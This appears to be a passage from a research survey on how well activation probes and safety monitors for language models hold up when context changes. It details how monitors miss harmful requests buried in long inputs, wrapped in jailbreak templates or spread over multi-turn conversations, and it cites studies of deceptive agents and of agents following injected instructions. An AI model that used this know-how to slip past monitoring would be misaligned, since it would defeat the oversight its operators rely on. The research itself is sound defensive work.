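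The lost share was typically 20% to 60%. It rose with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. These trends were broadly similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Much of the loss may come from features falling just below their thresholds rather than from a change in meaning. Suppose a feature becomes active above 0.5, and an adjective lowers its input from 0.6 to 0.4. The feature disappears although the activation has hardly moved. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost features that had been active in earlier layers were close to zero at the noun, and few were strongly negative. In the middle layers, around 60% of all lost features had been active earlier in the computation, so the model may already have used them.

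Bolik and colleagues considered two other explanations for the loss. They judged interference between overlapping directions too weak to explain its size and pattern. They also considered whether specific features were replacing general ones, but autoencoders designed to reduce such replacement showed similar losses. Some loss is inevitable in autoencoders that allow only a fixed number of active features, because each new feature displaces another.

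The main comparison is between phrases with and without adjectives, so it does not separate the effect of an adjective's meaning from the effect of adding any word. Placing a meaningless word of the same length before the noun would control for this.

### Dictionaries that take account of context

Sparse autoencoder training may contribute to these problems. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) showed that the usual training objective treats the features at each token as independent of those at earlier tokens. The objective also assumes that an activation needs about as many features at the start of a text as at the end.

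Their measurements contradict both assumptions. The number of dimensions needed to describe activations grew steadily with position in the text. A combination of the activations at the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in the current one. Some of this is automatic, since 500 random vectors in a 2,000-dimensional space would explain about a quarter of the variance, but the share was well above what independent tokens would produce.

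Lubana and colleagues therefore split each activation into two parts:

x_t = x_predictable,t + x_novel,t

An attention layer computes the predictable part of each activation from earlier activations, and a sparse autoencoder describes the rest. On Gemma 2 2B, this method reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders. The predictable part also matched the slowly changing component of the activations much better, with a similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the ordinary autoencoders.

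The predictable part separated the user's turns from the assistant's in chats, and it recovered the layout that a model learns from random walks on a grid of words. Replacing one word's code in this part with another word's changed the model's predictions as intended for four of nine words. Edits to the other codes did not work. These results suggest a dictionary can represent context explicitly instead of mixing it into every feature.

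They do not yet show that such a dictionary keeps the reading of a concept stable. The team did not test truth or deception before and after a conversation, and training was sometimes unstable in Llama models. The predictable part can also have many features active at once, which makes it harder to label. If a conversation gradually changes how a model encodes a claim, much of that change would probably appear in the predictable part.

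Refitting a probe requires labelled examples from the new context. If that context makes false answers the expected ones, the probe can learn the wrong concept again from those examples. The examples therefore need to include both true and false answers, with expected and unexpected cases of each.

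## How well do safety probes hold up when the context changes?

Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless requests and 75% of harmful ones. The table shows how these rates change if a new context, such as a long conversation before the request, shifts the scores while the threshold stays the same.

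| Effect of the context | Harmless flagged | Harmful flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Lowers every score by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| Raises every score by 1 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Lowers only harmful scores by 1 | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |

For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation s,

AUROC = Φ(gap / (s√2))

where gap is the distance between the two means and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. A shift common to all scores leaves the gap at 3, so AUROC does not change even when detection halves or false alarms increase ninefold. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, the rise from 1% to 9% would mean about 80,000 more false alarms. Moving the threshold by 1 would repair both cases. In the last row the gap has shrunk to 2, and no threshold can restore 75% detection at a 1% false positive rate.

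Tests of real safety probes show both kinds of failure, plus a third that comes from how a probe combines the scores of many tokens.

### Requests buried in long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data for most of the probes included short requests and synthetic multi-turn conversations, but no long inputs. To make the long test inputs, the team combined a request with several code repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

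| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, long inputs in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Attention probe, maximum over tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
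| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The linear probe averages its score over all tokens, which can explain its failure. If 100 tokens of a harmful request score +9 each and 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each, the average is still −1 to two decimal places. An attention probe uses a weighted average, with weights learned in training, but the code tokens still dilute the request's score. Each request token would need 9,000 times the weight of a code token for the request to receive half of the total weight.

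Taking the maximum probe score over tokens avoids diluting a brief harmful signal, but it gives a harmless input many chances to trigger an alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, and these events were independent, 59% of harmless inputs with 900,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm.

The rolling attention probe is a compromise. It computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

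score = max_t ( Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j ), summing over the ten tokens that end at t

where v_j is the score of token j and α_j is its weight. This probe caught 97% of long attacks and flagged about 1% of long harmless inputs, without any long inputs in training. The harmful request must therefore have remained readable at some tokens in much the same form as in short inputs. Training an ordinary attention probe on long inputs worked about as well on them, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

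The team set each probe's threshold on short inputs only, so some of the misses on long inputs may come from a threshold that no longer fits. We can't tell from the table whether the misses come from this or from the probes ranking long inputs less accurately.

Failures on multi-turn attacks were harder to fix. These attacks begin with harmless or ambiguous questions and become malicious over several turns. The rolling attention probe still missed about a quarter of them, even though its training data contained such conversations. Gemini itself missed fewer but flagged a fifth of the harmless conversations about security.

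### Harmful requests that the last token does not reveal

Many probes read only the last token of the prompt. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained such probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on new harmful requests, both alone and inside jailbreak templates. These templates surround a request with role-play or other text meant to make the model comply.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
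|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The harmless prompts came from a benchmark of questions that sound dangerous but are not. The probes already flagged 23% to 36% of them, which left little room to lower the threshold.

Each probe first compresses the activation to 64 numbers, so it responds only to movement within a 64-dimensional part of the activation space. For any direction d, the share that the probe can respond to is

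E = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

where Πd is the component of d within that part. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have a share of about 64/4,096, or 1.6%. The direction from harmless to harmful training prompts had 9% to 13%. The direction from harmless training prompts to missed jailbreaks had only 2.4% to 3.5%. The missed jailbreaks thus differed from harmless prompts mostly in ways the probe could not register, though much of that difference may just reflect the template. Giving the probe 1,024 numbers instead of 64 raised detection by 6 points in Llama and 1 point in Mistral, and lowered it by 8 points in OLMo.

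The same probes often gave high scores at earlier tokens. In all 279 missed jailbreaks where Doda could locate the original request, the probe fired at that request. But the probe also fired somewhere in every harmless prompt from the benchmark, so a high score at the request is weak evidence by itself.

A better test uses the whole sequence of activations. Doda fitted one simple statistical model to sequences from plain harmful prompts and another to sequences from harmless ones, then scored each new prompt by

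s = (1/T) [log p_harm − log p_harmless]

where T is the number of tokens and each p is the probability of the sequence under one of the models. The models were hidden Markov models, which assume that a sequence switches between a few unobserved states. Without seeing any jailbreaks in fitting, they recovered 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probe had missed. They flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless prompts, less than half as many as the probe did.

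However, the harmless test prompts had no jailbreak templates around them, so the sequence models may have partly recognised the templates' unusual text instead of the harmful requests. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would control for this. Doda presents the models as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector.

### Agreement across a segment

A probe that reacts to its highest-scoring tokens can mistake vocabulary for intent, because a biologist and an attacker may use the same technical terms. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tried to reduce such errors by making a probe rely on more than one piece of evidence. They averaged token scores over windows of 16 tokens and trained the probe on the mean of the eight highest windows:

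z = (1/8) Σ z̄_t, over the eight highest windows

Here z̄_t is the average score in the window that ends at token t. For harmless training examples, they added a penalty on variation between windows, which discourages isolated spikes. In use, the probe keeps a running average of window scores as text arrives.

On conversations about biological weapons, the method raised the AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B only from 0.974 to 0.982 compared with an earlier streaming probe. However, He and colleagues report that detection at a 1% false positive rate rose by 35.55%, apparently in percentage points. Most of the improvement was among the few highest-scoring harmless examples, which have little influence on AUROC.

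Requiring the windows to agree is a weaker condition than it sounds, because they overlap. A single token belongs to 16 consecutive windows, so one extreme token score can raise all eight of the highest window scores. Averaging within each window and penalising variation probably help suppress such spikes. In tests on biology, changing the pooling accounted for most of the gain, and the penalty added less.

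Words alone could still mislead the probe. The team wrote 448 harmless prompts that mentioned dangerous biological agents, such as crossword clues and requests to correct typing errors. Every probe did worse on these than on the main biology tests, although the new one still outperformed the earlier streaming probe in Llama and Qwen3 8B. The new probe also failed on some conversations about strategy in *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease. Long technical discussions remained difficult because a legitimate one can consistently resemble a harmful one over many windows.

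A probe design that works on one set of conversations may fail on another. He et al. rebuilt the rolling attention probe and scored it by the area under the detection curve between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, plotted on a log scale. In Llama, it scored 93 out of 100 on one biology test and 20 on another, compared with 96 and 68 for their own probe.

### A high AUROC with few detections

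In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment applications. They put the agents under pressure, for instance with a corrupted file or a message from someone in authority, and compared what each agent told the user with the record of what it had done. For probing, they replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and took the probe's highest token score in each run.

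A probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Gemini models. It caught all 37 runs with such claims at a 5% false positive rate, 21 (56.8%) at 2%, and only 7 (18.9%) at 1%. The worked example had almost the same AUROC but 75% detection at a 1% false positive rate. The probe evidently gave some harmless turns very high scores, which would be rare if scores were normally distributed. With only 37 positive runs, the true detection rate at a 1% false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%.

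The percentages also use different units, since detection refers to whole runs and the false positive rate to single turns. Runs averaged 16 turns across the benchmark, so independent false alarms in 2% of turns would affect 28% of honest runs. The team's counts suggest that the AUROC compares whole runs, and if it does, the share of honest runs flagged must be much lower. If a threshold catches 56.8% of positive runs and flags a share f of honest ones, the area above the ROC curve is at least f × (1 − 0.568). That area is only 0.021, so f is at most about 5%. The false alarms must therefore cluster in a few honest runs or occur in neutral turns of dishonest ones.

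Repeated checks usually do increase the number of false alarms. If each of n independent checks has a false positive rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a probe has a 5% chance of a false positive on each check, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% after five checks, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. A threshold that suits a single message may therefore be too low for a conversation.

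*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* shows that a fixed threshold can transfer badly in agents. The monitored agent, based on Qwen2.5 7B, read tool results that contained malicious instructions, and the monitor predicted whether the agent would follow them in each of ten attempts. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. At thresholds meant for 10%, two monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. The paper describes these results as preliminary because the 38 positive cases fell short of the planned minimum of 40.

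### A threshold for each kind of traffic

Calibration can fail even on single prompts if the harmless examples used to set the threshold are unlike the requests that users send. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training language models. At these thresholds, a linear probe on Llama 2 flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users, and another detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. With 200 prompts, sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points around 5%, which is too small to explain these rates.

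Recalibrating the detectors on real users' prompts brought their false positive rate closer to the target. It also showed that they missed many jailbreaks of some kinds, in some cases despite a high AUROC. Adjusting the threshold can restore the false positive rate in a new context, but the detector will still make errors where the scores of jailbreaks and harmless prompts overlap.

Each new threshold also needs enough harmless examples. Suppose an operator puts it at the highest score among m of them. The threshold is too low only if all m fall below the score that 5% of harmless cases exceed, and the chance of that is 0.95^m. Keeping this chance below 5% requires 59 examples. In general,

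m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

where α is the permitted false positive rate and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. For a 1% rate, the formula gives 299 examples. They must be independent, so 300 turns from one conversation would not do. In a web-agent test with only 23 independent harmless cases, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* could not certify a threshold even for a 10% rate, which needs 29.

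Operators could instead adjust thresholds continuously, without waiting for labels. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) analyses monitors that keep the share of alarms constant and points out that they adapt to slow changes of any kind. If harmful requests in the worked example gradually grew to 10% of all traffic and the monitor kept flagging the top 1%, its threshold would rise to about 4.3 and the detection rate would fall to 10%, while the alarm rate stayed on target. Regular checks against labelled examples would reveal the problem.

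### Training data, layers and features

Varied training data helped most when it included the type of input the probe would later run on. Training on long inputs cut Kramár et al.'s miss rate on long attacks from 88% to 1%, but on multi-turn attacks only from 36% to 29%. Variety isn't always necessary. A probe that He et al. trained only on English conversations had an AUROC of 0.999 in English and 0.997 in other languages. Natarajan et al. found that for deception probes, the system prompts in the training data mattered far more than the set of facts.

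Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, compared the effects of training data and probe design more systematically. They trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct, using their benchmark, ProbeDrift, in which the training data becomes less similar to the test data step by step. A score of 1 means the probe ranks answers from least to most reliable as well as possible, and 0 means it does no better than random. The table shows scores for one type of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three short-answer datasets.

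| Training data | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training examples | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Several other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

All the probes had the same number of training examples, so the rise from 0.26 to 0.46 suggests that variety helped even without more data. The middle layer was better in every row, by a little on familiar data and by much more after most changes of data. Averaging activations over the answer did about as well as using its last token on familiar data (0.58 against 0.57), but better after a change (0.27 against 0.20).

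These improvements did not make the probes reliable. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer, which requires no training to use, scored 0.57 on the same datasets. For long answers, the middle-layer probe dropped from 0.32 to 0.12 or less after every change. These probes predicted whether answers were correct, so the same choices may not suit a probe that detects harmful requests.

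Probe performance also depends on where in a layer the activations come from. He et al. compared the residual stream with the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. On chemical weapons, probes on feed-forward outputs scored 7 to 12 points higher than probes on the residual stream on the scale that emphasises low false positive rates. On biological weapons, the best source depended on the model. They did not test whether block outputs change less than the residual stream when the context changes, so the advantage may be unrelated to stability.

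### Scores relative to anchor examples

A probe can also describe an activation by its position among known examples. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, measured the angle between an input's activation and those of 300 or 600 reference examples, which they call anchors:

R(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(a_k))]

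Here g(x) joins the activations of input x from all layers into one vector, and a₁ to a_k are the anchors. A linear probe takes the k angles as input.

The team mainly studied moving probes between models, but they also changed the dataset while keeping the model fixed. Anchored probes beat ordinary ones in every transfer between trivia datasets. Between two sets of maths problems, their AUROC was 0.753, compared with 0.630 for ordinary probes. Anchoring brought no gain in safety monitoring, where anchored probes averaged 0.779 and ordinary ones 0.783. When the probe moved from curated prompts to real conversations, the new inputs were farther from the anchors, which may partly explain the lack of gain.

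The choice of anchors, the examples a detector compares inputs with, can also favour some attacks over others. One of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested ranks an input's similarity to 1,600 harmless and malicious anchors. When they replaced some malicious anchors with examples that resembled one kind of jailbreak, the detector could become better at catching that kind but worse at catching others.

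Bakker and Louizos left long and multi-turn contexts to future work. Researchers could place the anchors after the same conversation as the monitored request. A shift common to all inputs would then cancel out of Euclidean distances between activations, but not out of angles unless they also subtracted the mean. Running hundreds of anchors after every conversation would take a lot of compute, so this would work better for a few standard contexts, such as fixed system prompts.

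### Passing uncertain cases to a text classifier

Developers can also accept that a probe will be unreliable in some contexts and have a language model read the text when the probe's score is inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues passed inputs that scored below a lower threshold, flagged those above an upper one, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the rest. Referring 8% of inputs to Gemini cost about a fiftieth as much as having it read everything, and gave a lower overall error than the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide.

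This arrangement limits the damage from a moderate shift. In the worked example, if the thresholds are 1 and 4 and the second classifier makes no mistakes, the combination misses 2% of harmful requests and sends 16% of harmless ones to the second classifier. If the context lowers every score by 1, misses rise to 16%, compared with 63% for the single threshold. If it raises every score by 1, the main effect is that half of the harmless requests go to the second classifier.

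The second classifier still can't correct the probe's confident mistakes. It never receives a request that scores below the lower threshold, and dilution in a long input can push a score that low. An operator could also send it any input that is unlike the training data, whatever the input's score. Stacey and colleagues used a related idea to predict whether answers were correct, relying less on the probe and more on the model's own answer probability as activations moved away from the training data. With short answers, this kept the method's score in Llama at 0.57 or above after every change of dataset. With long answers, the score stayed close to zero because answer probability was uninformative too.

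To add much to a probe, the text classifier must also succeed where the probe fails. In He and colleagues' test with dangerous terms in harmless prompts, a language model fine-tuned as a classifier lost about as much accuracy as the probes did, which suggests that the same words mislead both methods.

### Shifted representations or unfamiliar data?

Doda's experiment gives the best evidence that a change of context shifted the representation a safety probe reads. Detection dropped when the same requests were put inside jailbreak templates, so differences between requests cannot explain the drop. The probes also detected 96% to 100% of plain requests from two other benchmarks of harmful requests, so they could handle unfamiliar requests. The templates must have changed the activation at the last token in a way that affected the probe's output. It is still unknown whether they rotated the direction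 that encodes harm. Refitting the probe on harmful and harmless requests inside the same templates would test this.

Stacey and colleagues did refit their probes, and linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately still worked well. The activations therefore still carried information about correctness, but encoded it differently in different datasets. However, the datasets differed in their questions and tasks, not in the text before a fixed question. The refitted probes may also have found a different correlate of correctness in each dataset.

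The false alarms on real users' prompts are evidence only that the data was unfamiliar. These harmless requests differed from those used for calibration, so they could have scored higher even if the model encoded harm in exactly the same way. *AgentDecept* did not compare contexts, so its low detection rates at strict thresholds show an overlap between scores rather than a shift.

A probe can still work on text that looks nothing like its training data. He et al. encoded conversations with five ciphers, including one that replaced each letter with a number. At first the probe's AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.64, because the model could not understand the text. After the team fine-tuned the model to understand a cipher, the same frozen probe scored between 0.97 and 0.99. The model evidently represented the harmful content in nearly the same way as in the probe's training data.

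None of these tests used a conversation like those that reversed the scores for true and false answers, so it is unclear whether harm scores can reverse too. A direct test would place matched harmful and harmless requests after several contexts of equal length: an unrelated conversation, a role-play, a discussion of the same dangerous subject, and an instruction to think about something else. The last is included because such instructions can weaken a monitor's signal in copying tasks. In each context, researchers would compare the frozen probe, the same probe with a new threshold, and a refitted probe. This would help them tell whether the context shifts all the scores together or changes the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.
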